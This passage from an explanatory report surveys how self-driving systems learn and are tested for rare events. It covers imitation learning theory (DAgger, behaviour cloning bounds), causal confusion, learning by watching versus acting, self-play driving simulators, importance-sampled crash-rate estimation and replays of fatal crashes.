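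Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a network on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
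3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds the answers to all the earlier data, trains a new network on everything, and goes back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, because a poor network ends up in situations that a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, the developer keeps the network that did best in validation.

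If a network has error rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, its extra loss over a drive of T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake adds only one step's loss and is easily corrected, u is 1 and the bound for the same drive is 0.1 instead of 100. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive.

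The comparison slightly favors DAgger because it assumes the same ε for both methods, and a network may match the expert less closely across the wider range of situations that DAgger collects. The value of u matters more. If one wrong swerve puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u is close to 1,000 and the bound is back to 100. Mistakes like this are common in emergencies, so the guarantee is weakest for the events this report is about.

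DAgger is also hard to use safely on public roads, because it requires letting a half-trained car drift towards the kerb. A simulator avoids the danger, but the expert can still give the correct action only for situations that come up.

### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² penalty is a much less general weakness of behaviour cloning than researchers had assumed for more than a decade. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training penalty equal to the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the network gave to the expert's action.

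They count whole drives instead of single steps. The learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive with no disagreement loses no value, and a drive with one loses at most its whole value. So if the learner and the expert disagree in one drive out of 1,000, the average loss is at most a thousandth of a drive's value, whether the drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

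The last step is to show that training makes such drives rare. With the logarithmic loss, the chance that a drive contains a disagreement falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of recorded drives, and grows with the complexity of the possible networks. It doesn't depend on the length of the drives. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which fixed the error rate per step at one in 10,000. Longer drives contain more examples, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions the error rate per step falls as the drives get longer.

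The conditions are that some setting of the network can reproduce the expert exactly, that the same network makes the decision at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Almost all practical systems meet the second condition, but human drivers often don't meet the other two. They react to things that no sensor picks up, and a driver who could equally well change lanes or stay put will sometimes do each. When the expert varies, the guaranteed bound on the loss falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. In general, letting the learner act doesn't improve that rate.

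Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by having networks copy other networks. The copies' losses did not grow appreciably with task length for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. They did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated expert. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could in principle match the expert, but there is no such guarantee when a network copies a person.

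Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where acting helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move, so a learner that can practise does not need to learn the first move well. In another, a place the expert never visits contains information about what the expert would do, and only a learner that goes there can find it. They call these examples somewhat contrived, but the reasoning behind them is plausible for driving. Good drivers rarely skid, so recordings of them contain little about how to recover from a skid.

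For rare events, the more serious limit is that all these guarantees are averages over the kind of driving in the recordings. A network that fails every time on an event that occurs once in 100,000 drives loses, on average, at most a hundred-thousandth of a drive's value. If the developer has 10,000 recorded drives, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains the event. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the car drives into the flood. DAgger has the same limitation, because it also trains on whatever happens to come up. The theory of compounding error covers unfamiliar situations that a system reaches through its own mistakes, but rare events can put it in one when it has made none.

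### What a robust system must have learned

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that a system that copes well with a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the system's decisions are optimal.

The proof reconstructs the model from the system's decisions. Suppose a pedestrian at a kerb steps out with some unknown probability, whatever the car does, and slowing is worthwhile only if the risk of the pedestrian stepping out is above 10 per cent. An examiner tells the system there is a chance, q, that a barrier is holding the pedestrian back, and gradually raises q. If an optimal system stops slowing when q reaches 50 per cent, half the risk without a barrier must equal 10 per cent, so that risk is 20 per cent. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions like this, about changes to every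 variable, reveal all the relevant probabilities and which variables cause which. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missed.

They also proved the converse, that a system with a good causal model has the information it needs to choose well after such changes. This supports the idea that practice on listed events could help with unlisted ones. A network that has learned why people step into the road has information it can use when the person is wearing a rain cape, which it may lack if it has learned only what such scenes look like.

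However, the theorem assumes that the system can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and no real system is known to do that. Richens and Everitt expect a system robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. The theorem also covers only tasks such as image classification, where the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine success. It doesn't cover driving, where braking changes what the car behind does, though they expect the result to extend to such tasks. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), studies agents that pursue goals and finds that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate result doesn't need to learn how its actions change the world.

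The theorem also covers only interventions on variables that already exist, such as moving an object or altering how often people cross, and this restriction matters for unforeseen events. Richens and Everitt say that adding new variables doesn't naturally fit this description. New variations of listed events mostly fit it, but a tsunami arguably doesn't unless the system's model already included moving water.

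The theorem concerns what a robust system has learned, however it learned it, so it doesn't show that a system must act in order to learn. Recordings of other people's experiments might be enough. But Richens and Everitt do rule out a training method that produces this robustness from data that leave the causes ambiguous. In the crossing example, no training method that used only the 1,000 recordings could guarantee the right decision under both explanations.

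### Experience or observation

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for learning by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, continuously and over years. They also write that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped" as the learner improves. This applies to a fixed library of simulated scenarios as much as to text.

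Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. A proof checker applies the actual rules of mathematics, so practice with it has no sim-to-real gap. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems trained in simulators mastered closed problems with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They want rewards to come from measured consequences in the world instead of from human judgements made in advance, but when a car mishandles an emergency, that consequence may be a crash.

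Sutton and Khurram Javed also propose what they call the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, summarised it for a talk by Javed as the claim that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the learner, which cannot represent the best way of behaving in it even in principle. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) describe a small agent that cannot store all the information the world offers, and take this as a reason for learning to continue after deployment. According to a blog post, *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, Sutton recently said in a talk at MIT that the world is always larger and more complex than any dataset.

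If they are right, no list of scenarios will be complete, as Marron and colleagues argued on other grounds. But continued learning works best for changes that last. A car that learns from experience can adapt to roadworks that stay for a month, because it will pass them again, but not to a mattress that falls off a lorry two seconds ahead. A fleet can share what one car learned, which helps the next time something similar happens. A small learner that keeps adjusting to what it meets most often may well lose what it knew about rare events.

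Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that machines should learn a world model largely by observation, much as infants learn that unsupported objects fall, and then plan by predicting the results of possible actions. This is attractive for rare events because a car can't practise in a real tsunami, but videos of tsunamis exist. The weakness, as in the crossing example, is that a video shows what followed from somebody else's choices. LeCun's approach leaves room for some data about the machine's own actions, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 combined a large amount of video with a little robot data.

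The positions are closer than they sound in slogans, because Silver and Sutton also want systems to plan with a world model and to keep correcting it through interaction. Much of the disagreement is about how much acting the model needs, and experiments can measure that for common situations. Investors also have a stake in the answer now. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post from March, reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of around a billion dollars.

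### What the learner is acting on

Arguments for interaction often overlook what the learner interacts with. An engineer who builds the crossing in a simulator has to program the pedestrians either to respond to slowing cars or to cross regardless. After a million trials, a learner can know beyond doubt which rule the engineer chose, but not whether real pedestrians follow it. If the engineer guessed wrong, practice trains the car to handle behavior it won't meet on the road.

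A learned world model has the same problem. If its developer trains it only on the 1,000 recordings, it will predict that 5 per cent of people step out when the car keeps its speed, which is the rate in the recordings. If the drivers were in fact reacting to something that the sensors missed, the true figure for a car that always keeps its speed is 22 per cent. A system that practises inside this model learns by acting, in a closed loop, but will still underestimate the danger by a factor of more than four. More practice inside the model could not correct the figure, but better sensors, recordings from places with speed humps, or tests with a real car could.

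Acting in the real world shows the true consequences of an action, but only for events that occur. A car that learns by acting meets a once-in-10-million-mile event no more often than a car that only records, unless its own behaviour provokes the event. Each time the event occurs, the car gets one attempt at it. If a developer needed 30 attempts to tell two explanations apart, about the number required to distinguish a probability of 5 per cent from one of 22 per cent, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take 75 weeks to collect them. For an event that happens once in a billion miles, it would take about 144 years.

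## Learning experiments that compare watching with acting

Researchers cannot wait 144 years for an event to recur, so they compare watching with acting in situations they can stage many times, most famously in an experiment with kittens.

### The kitten carousel

For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled a gondola that carried the other kitten past nearly the same views. Held and Hein then tested each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a deep drop on the other. In the main group of eight pairs, the kittens that had walked kept to the shallow side, while the carried kittens showed no sign of telling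 the two sides apart. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens also kept to the shallow side.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes similar results from Held's experiments with people. People who wore prisms that shifted everything to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Letting them control the wheelchair didn't help. Held's team concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour they need to adjust. If something similar is true of machines, a simulated car that brakes differently from the real one may give them the wrong kind of practice.

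Other laboratories had trouble repeating some of this work, especially the kitten study. A later team suspected that the carried kittens had been bored. It kept some kittens still while they watched toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth without walking, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

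But even the kittens watching toy cars weren't entirely passive. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could see how their own movements changed the view. They also mention another reading of the original result, in which the carried kittens saw depth well but hadn't learned which leg movements went with it. In one of Hein and Held's follow-ups, kittens used one eye while walking and the other while being carried, and later passed the cliff test only with the eye they had used for walking. This is evidence against general timidity as the explanation, but boredom could still explain the result if the kittens lost interest whenever they were carried.

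The kitten studies show that a passive animal can fail to learn from views that an active one learns from, but they don't show that walking is necessary. Boredom isn't a problem in experiments on neural networks, because a training procedure uses every frame of a recording whether or not anything interesting happens in it.

### When more information makes an imitator drive worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect guide to whether the driver is braking, so the network that sees it can learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never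 starts.

De Haan and colleagues tested this effect on five simulated tasks: getting a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on the same expert demonstrations. Some also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous one is a good clue to the next.

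All the networks predicted the expert's choices well on recordings they had not trained on. When they acted on their own, the networks without the extra clue approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the clue needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the network with the clue predicted the recordings better but played worse.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues relied on an experiment that Wang and colleagues had run in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang and colleagues trained two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's recent path.

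| Measure | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted human driving better but had nearly twice as many collisions, so it would have scored higher on an open-loop test despite being the worse driver. The collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6, and Wang and colleagues did not themselves attribute the result to causal confusion. But two earlier driving projects also found that adding history made a cloned driver worse, so the pattern is probably real, though its explanation isn't settled.

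### Repairing the confusion with a few trials

The repair that de Haan and colleagues propose needs surprisingly little acting:

1. Train one network on the recordings while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it can work with any subset.
2. Let it attempt the task with one subset hidden, and record its total score.
3. Estimate from the scores so far which inputs help and which hurt, choose another subset accordingly, and repeat.

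For Pong, the network had 30 inputs, which have about a billion possible subsets, but the method doesn't have to try them all because it estimates a separate contribution for each input. On the valley and hopping tasks, it recovered most of the lost performance after tens of attempts and identified which inputs the expert had used. GAIL, another method that learns by acting, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well at hopping. In Pong and one other Atari game, the repaired network performed as well as one that had never received the misleading clue.

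De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations, as DAgger does. Their method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds on the valley task and tens of thousands on the hopping task to reach similar scores. But their method didn't work on the Atari games, and trial and error gave better final results overall.

A few attempts were enough because the network had already learned from the recordings several ways to drive that all fitted the data, and it needed to act only to find out which was right. The 20 approaches to the pedestrian crossing in the earlier example serve the same purpose.

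The repair is less likely to work for rare events. It can choose only among inputs the network has, so it can't help if the expert was reacting to something the sensors missed. The misleading clue also has to cause errors during the trials. A car that brakes only when its brake light is on will reveal the fault at the first junction. But if a car recognises floodwater only by the brake lights of the cars ahead, the fault will stay hidden unless someone sends the car towards a flood on an empty road.

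De Haan and colleagues tested the repair only on their simple tasks, and it worked less well when each input mixed causes with irrelevant clues. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) reduces the acting further by changing only the situation where a demonstration starts. It doesn't need a score or further questions to the expert. However, it was also tested on simple tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

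### Learning to experiment by watching

A learner might also pick up the habit of experimenting from recordings of other people's experiments. The strongest result in favour of observation is based on this idea and comes from *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023).

Suppose five quantities, A to E, affect one another in some unknown way, and a learner can set any of them and observe the rest. An expert who wants to make E as large as possible sets each quantity in turn, notes the effects, and then chooses the best action. The expert runs the same sequence of experiments whatever the causes are, so a network that copies the sequence faithfully will run the right experiments even on a new system. It then has to work out the best action from the results in its memory. This is ordinary prediction,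 and nothing about causality prevents a network from learning it by imitation. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network will actually apply what it learned to unfamiliar results.

To find out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network by behaviour cloning on recordings of such an expert. The recordings covered 1,277 patterns of cause and effect, and the strengths of the effects varied between episodes. D did not affect E in any of these patterns, even indirectly. At test time, D was on the strongest route for influencing E, so the network could do well only by discovering a link that was never present in its training.

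The network earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value of E or acting on whatever correlated most strongly with E. In another test, five of ten quantities were relevant, and the network experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen anyone experiment on.

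The network's success depended on experimenting with the system itself and on training with a wide variety of patterns. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the experimenting phase or let the network only watch the system during it. With 428 patterns in training instead of 1,277, the network coped less well with new ones, and with 195 it did badly and began to overfit. That drop should worry a developer who hopes that practice on listed events will carry over to others, since even 195 patterns was a fair number for a system with only five parts.

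### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues then used a harder game in which the network takes pixels as input. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determines the reward, but the player isn't told which. If it's shape, the player earns a reward for picking up the object whose shape differs from the others. Before the final choice, the player can use a wand to change objects and test each property.

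During training, the network also had to predict a sentence that explained each result, for instance that shape mattered and the object was the only square one. Without this extra task, it learned much worse.

Explanations helped even when the recordings couldn't show which property earned the reward. In one set of training data, the rewarded object was always odd in all three ways. When each property was later odd in a different object, networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the odd shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the odd texture. At the pedestrian crossing, a driver who said "she's looking at her phone, she's about to step out" would likewise supply the reason for braking, which the 1,000 silent recordings leave out. But a wrong explanation would presumably influence the network just as strongly. The game supplied correct explanations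 automatically, whereas human drivers are often mistaken about why they braked.

The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Lampinen and colleagues described the game in words and gave the model four worked examples in which, say, only colour or shape mattered. The model could then experiment and choose correctly when texture mattered, as long as the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

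This success was fragile. The researchers used the best of ten sets of examples for each condition, although they judged the sets on the familiar properties, not the withheld one. Texture was easier than colour or shape, but the model did far worse with texture when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. Developers now commonly add interactive training to language models, so the result matters mainly as evidence of what a model can learn from prediction alone.

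Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn by acting to be more robust, and their own systems are tiny compared with the real world. For any car, I think the harder limit is time. In their setting, a network gets five experiments before anything is at stake. A careful driver on a road that might be icy touches the brakes to see whether the tyres grip, and a network could copy that habit and use it on a surface no recording contains. It could also edge forward when an officer's gesture is unclear and watch what the officer does. But it would have no time to test anything if a mattress fell off a lorry two seconds ahead.

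### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tests learning by observation on physical robots instead of in toy worlds. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, has argued for learning mostly by watching, and the paper tests that view. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the network had to predict a compressed description of the missing parts instead of every pixel. This lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

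A robot can't learn from video alone what its own commands will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the first network and trained a second one on top of it with less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The first network had trained on about 16,000 times as much video. The second network learned to predict what the camera would show next, given the arm's movement. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, without labels to distinguish them.

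For each task, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. The software tries many sequences of movements in the world model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. The robot makes the first movement, then looks again and replans.

Assran and colleagues ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tests of simple reaching, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object, and did far better than Octo, a cloned network pretrained on more than a million robot recordings. Each success rate comes from only ten trials per laboratory. For picking and placing, the researchers also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal.

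People operated the arm in those 62 hours of recordings, so V-JEPA 2 learned entirely from observation and never chose an action during training. But the recordings included movements along with their consequences, which ordinary video lacks, and when the robot acted, it could correct itself after every movement. This is a good result for learning by watching, but in a setting where mistakes were easy to correct, because nothing else on the table moved on its own and the arm did not have to act quickly.

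### Adding practice to recorded driving

Yiren Lu and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in traffic in a Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained one driving network by imitation alone on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, and another on the same recordings plus reinforcement learning in simulation, with simple penalties for unsafe driving. They then sorted test scenarios by how likely each was to lead to a collision.

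Imitation did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38 per cent. This pattern fits the theory of compounding error.

However, well over half of the failures remained after practice. The scenarios also came from ordinary driving logs, so the "hardest" ones were dangerous versions of situations that Waymo's cars had already encountered. The test also took place in simulation, where other road users may not react as real ones would.

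### Driving without any human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a driving system trained without human driving data. The system learned in a fast simulator called Gigaflow, where all the road users ran on the same network. In *self-play*, a system practises against copies of itself, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the system does. Some copies drove cautiously and others aggressively, depending on settings that changed what the score rewarded.

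The network practised over 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered on real roads by June 2026. Apple's researchers then tested it in three other driving simulators, partly on recorded scenes with human drivers, and it beat the best earlier systems.

They also reported an average of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road in a long test. The other road users in that test were copies of the same network, so the figure partly measures how well the network drives among copies of itself. The tests on recorded scenes are better evidence that the skill carries over to human traffic.

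Self-play is attractive for rare events because nobody has to script them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that as the simulated drivers improve, they keep producing dangerous encounters that hardly ever appear in human driving logs. For example, a badly timed merge between two aggressive drivers can occur repeatedly even if no engineer thought of it. But self-play can only produce events that the simulator allows. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians move according to the same equations as its cars. Those equations describe something that steers, so a pedestrian can't jump sideways. SHRED gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate ways of moving and separate goals, still without using human examples.

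Self-play also has difficulty with traffic because much of it is convention. Copies of one network could learn to pass each other on either side of a narrow road, and either side would work as long as every copy chose the same one. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for actions that a model trained on human driving rates as likely, and reports results competitive with the best imitation methods. Self-play would not teach a car what a police officer's raised palm means either, because that meaning comes from human convention rather than the physics of driving.

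### What the 2026 studies add

A team that hopes to put a self-driving system on the roads of Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's result with different software. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the team's networks fell short of Gigaflow's performance, although the settings for cautious and aggressive driving did produce the intended variety. Because the software differed, this doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on one group's result.

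Much of the other work this year tries to train self-play networks on a view of the road. Gigaflow's network received a list of cars and lanes, but a real car has to find them in camera images. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) draws the simulated scene from the driver's position using simple boxes and lines, which is fast enough for large-scale practice. The drawings leave out appearance, so a network trained on them would still have to learn elsewhere to tell an officer from a person in a dark coat. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also uses a driver's-eye view, and replaces reinforcement learning with a version of DAgger because a large network would otherwise need too much practice.

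Yin et al. also describe a variant of self-play in which a second program, the teacher, proposes difficult but solvable situations. This makes drivers more robust to rare situations, but the teacher, too, can only propose situations that the simulator can represent.

### How much acting was enough

The amount of acting in these experiments ranges from tens of attempts to 1.6 billion kilometres, and most of the difference comes from what the learner already had. De Haan's networks had good demonstrations and only needed to discard a misleading clue, whereas Gigaflow's network had to learn to drive from scratch. The experiments suggest that a developer with plenty of recordings should use practice to resolve questions the recordings leave open and to teach the system to recover from its own mistakes.

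These experiments also suggest that a learner can sometimes learn from others' actions. V-JEPA 2 learned from movements people had chosen, and Lampinen's network learned from an expert's experiments. Both still had to act and observe the results when they encountered something new, which is easy in a tabletop task but may be impossible in an emergency.

None of the experiments tested an entirely unforeseen kind of event. The closest was Lampinen's missing link between D and E, but the network had already been trained on both quantities and many other links, so this was a new variation on familiar material. V-JEPA 2 was tested in new rooms with new objects, but on familiar tasks. Gigaflow's network encountered human drivers for the first time, but in the familiar setting of roads with other cars.

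Part of the reason is that a researcher who deliberately stages an event in a test has, by definition, foreseen it. The closest practical substitute would be for one team to train the system and another to secretly choose test events of kinds that the first team had never listed. The share of those events that the system mishandled would be an estimate of its failure rate on new kinds of events, which counting events can't provide.

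## Studies that generate rare scenarios and measure failures in simulation

Whoever chooses the secret test events still has to stage them, usually in a simulator if they are dangerous. Most published studies do something easier. Some make dangers that engineers already know about happen often enough to measure how frequently a car crashes. Others generate events that no car has recorded, which is closer to what a secret test would need but much harder to check.

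### Making a rare crash common, then correcting for it

Suppose a simulated car crashes on one drive in a million, and its developer wants to estimate that rate to within about 10 per cent. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the developer needs about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million drives.

*Importance sampling* can give the same precision with far fewer drives. Suppose the car crashes only when the driver ahead brakes hard and the driver alongside cuts in. In recorded traffic, each of these happens independently on one drive in 1,000. The developer changes the simulator so that each happens on one drive in 10. The crash now occurs about once in 100 drives, so 10,000 drives produce about 100 crashes.

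To correct for the change, the developer weights each crash by the probability of that drive in recorded traffic divided by its probability in the altered simulator. Here each manoeuvre contributes a factor of 1/100, so a crash involving both has a weight of 10^-4. The weights of 100 such crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 drives gives the correct rate of one crash per million drives.

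This works only if the developer has made the right events more common. Suppose the car also crashes on one drive in a million when a motorcyclist passes between the lanes, and the changes make that crash ten times rarer in the simulator. The motorcycle crash will almost certainly not occur in 10,000 simulated drives, so the developer will report a crash rate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent, when the true rate is two in a million. The method is still correct on average, but only because about one developer in 1,000 would see the motorcycle crash. That developer would give it a weight of 10 and report a rate about 500 times too high.

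If the simulator can't produce a crash, its estimated rate stays at zero however many drives the developer runs. The weights also depend on the developer's estimate of how often each event happens in real traffic. If hard braking and cutting in are each twice as common as the developer thinks, the true crash rate is four times the estimate, and running more drives will make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it.

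Long drives cause another problem. A drive's weight is the product of the weights for every decision the developer altered, so after hundreds of altered decisions, most drives have tiny weights and a few have enormous ones that dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng give this as one reason many earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few moving vehicles.

### Teaching traffic when to misbehave

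In earlier work on this problem at the University of Michigan, Liu, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the traffic around the car they were testing (Feng, Sun et al., 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The other vehicles nearly always drive as people did in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it has learned. Because the network changes few decisions, the importance weights stay manageable.

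The curse of rarity makes such a network hard to train, since at most moments nothing any vehicle does could cause a crash. Feng and colleagues estimated at each step how likely a crash was within a short time, such as the next second. They deleted the steps where that likelihood was negligible and joined the remaining steps, so the result of a drive affects training only through decisions that could have influenced whether a crash happened.

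They first tried this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and earned 20 points whenever that car crashed. The method discarded 80.5 per cent of drives completely and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the start, while the version that discarded data learned to cause more crashes. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in, and in another, a vehicle cut in and the car swerved into a neighbouring vehicle.

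Engineers can find a weakness from crashes like these, but not how often it would matter. To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues used a different score, which penalises each crash according to its weight. A crash has a large weight if it is more likely in recorded traffic than in the altered simulator. The penalty therefore trains the network to produce such crashes more often, which lowers their weight.

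They also found that the network shouldn't select its own training drives. When it did, crashes became more common during training, but the finished test environment underestimated the true crash rate. This would be expected if the network had concentrated on some types of crashes and neglected others, as in the motorcycle example.

The savings were large:

| Setting | Tests needed with ordinary traffic | Tests needed with trained traffic | Ratio |
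|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

All these figures are for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10^-7 to 3.21 × 10^-3 per test, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. About 30 crashes of equal weight would have been enough for this precision, but the 91,000 tests needed include roughly 290 crashes.

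Feng and colleagues checked the correction by running 234 million ordinary tests and about 3 million with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two sets agreed on the rates of different crash types, the speeds at impact and how close the near misses were. But both sets were based on the same simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match ordinary simulation on average. They argue that ordinary simulation represents real roads because they built it from recorded driving, but this comparison can't test that claim.

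For the last two rows of the table, the researchers drove a Lincoln saloon running Autoware, an open-source driving system, around two test tracks in Michigan. Using a real car in virtual traffic let them test real steering and braking without putting anyone at risk. They calculated the ratios for the tracks rather than driving the 25 million ordinary tests. The estimates are for a real car in simulated traffic, which is not the same as a crash rate on public roads.

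The simulation also covered only some kinds of hazards. Feng and colleagues mainly modeled two of the six layers in a standard scheme they cite for describing scenarios, the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. They suggest that adding others, such as weather, would take large-scale data collection. The simulation never includes an officer at a traffic light that has gone out, so it can't produce crashes involving one. Feng and colleagues also measured failures without trying to reduce them, and left training on the generated near misses for later work.

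### Replaying fatal crashes

Police records of real crashes are another source of dangerous scenes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected the fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo has run its driverless taxis. They kept the 72 crashes for which they had a map and in which a passenger vehicle was one of the first two parties to collide, then worked out how each vehicle had been moving before the impact.

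They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and reran the scene. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move had started the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

When the software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash. This is less impressive than it sounds because many fatal crashes start with a drunk, distracted or speeding driver. Replacing that driver with a Waymo car, which is designed to obey traffic laws, often removes the cause.

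In the responder's role, which is the harder test, the software prevented 32 of 39 collisions (82 per cent) and made another four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the software's vehicle from behind, much as in the original crash. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of the collision in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

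Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, warn that these results are not a full estimate of safety. They ran each simulation once, without varying the details that a police report leaves uncertain. If the other car had turned half a second later, an avoided crash might have become a collision, or the reverse. Repeating each simulation with a range of plausible timings would show how many of the 32 successes were narrow.

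The comparison with the original drivers also sets a low standard, since every crash on the list is one that a human failed to avoid. A follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, sets a higher one by comparing Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model takes over only once a conflict has begun, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from cautious driving beforehand. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report that, in the 16 conflicts that the car entered, the software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and the human model removed 84 per cent. An attentive person would therefore have prevented most of the harm too, but the software left less than half as much risk.

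The bigger limitation for unforeseen events is that the scenes come from a register of fatal crashes, which contains situations that people handled badly. It provides little information about situations that are easy for people but hard for a driverless car, such as following an officer's hand signals. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a widely deployed driverless fleet may have a different mix of crashes. They also warn that judging the software by these fatal crashes alone would risk fitting its design to them, so Waymo adds such cases to a larger library of thousands of scenarios.

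### A simulator trained on other people's videos

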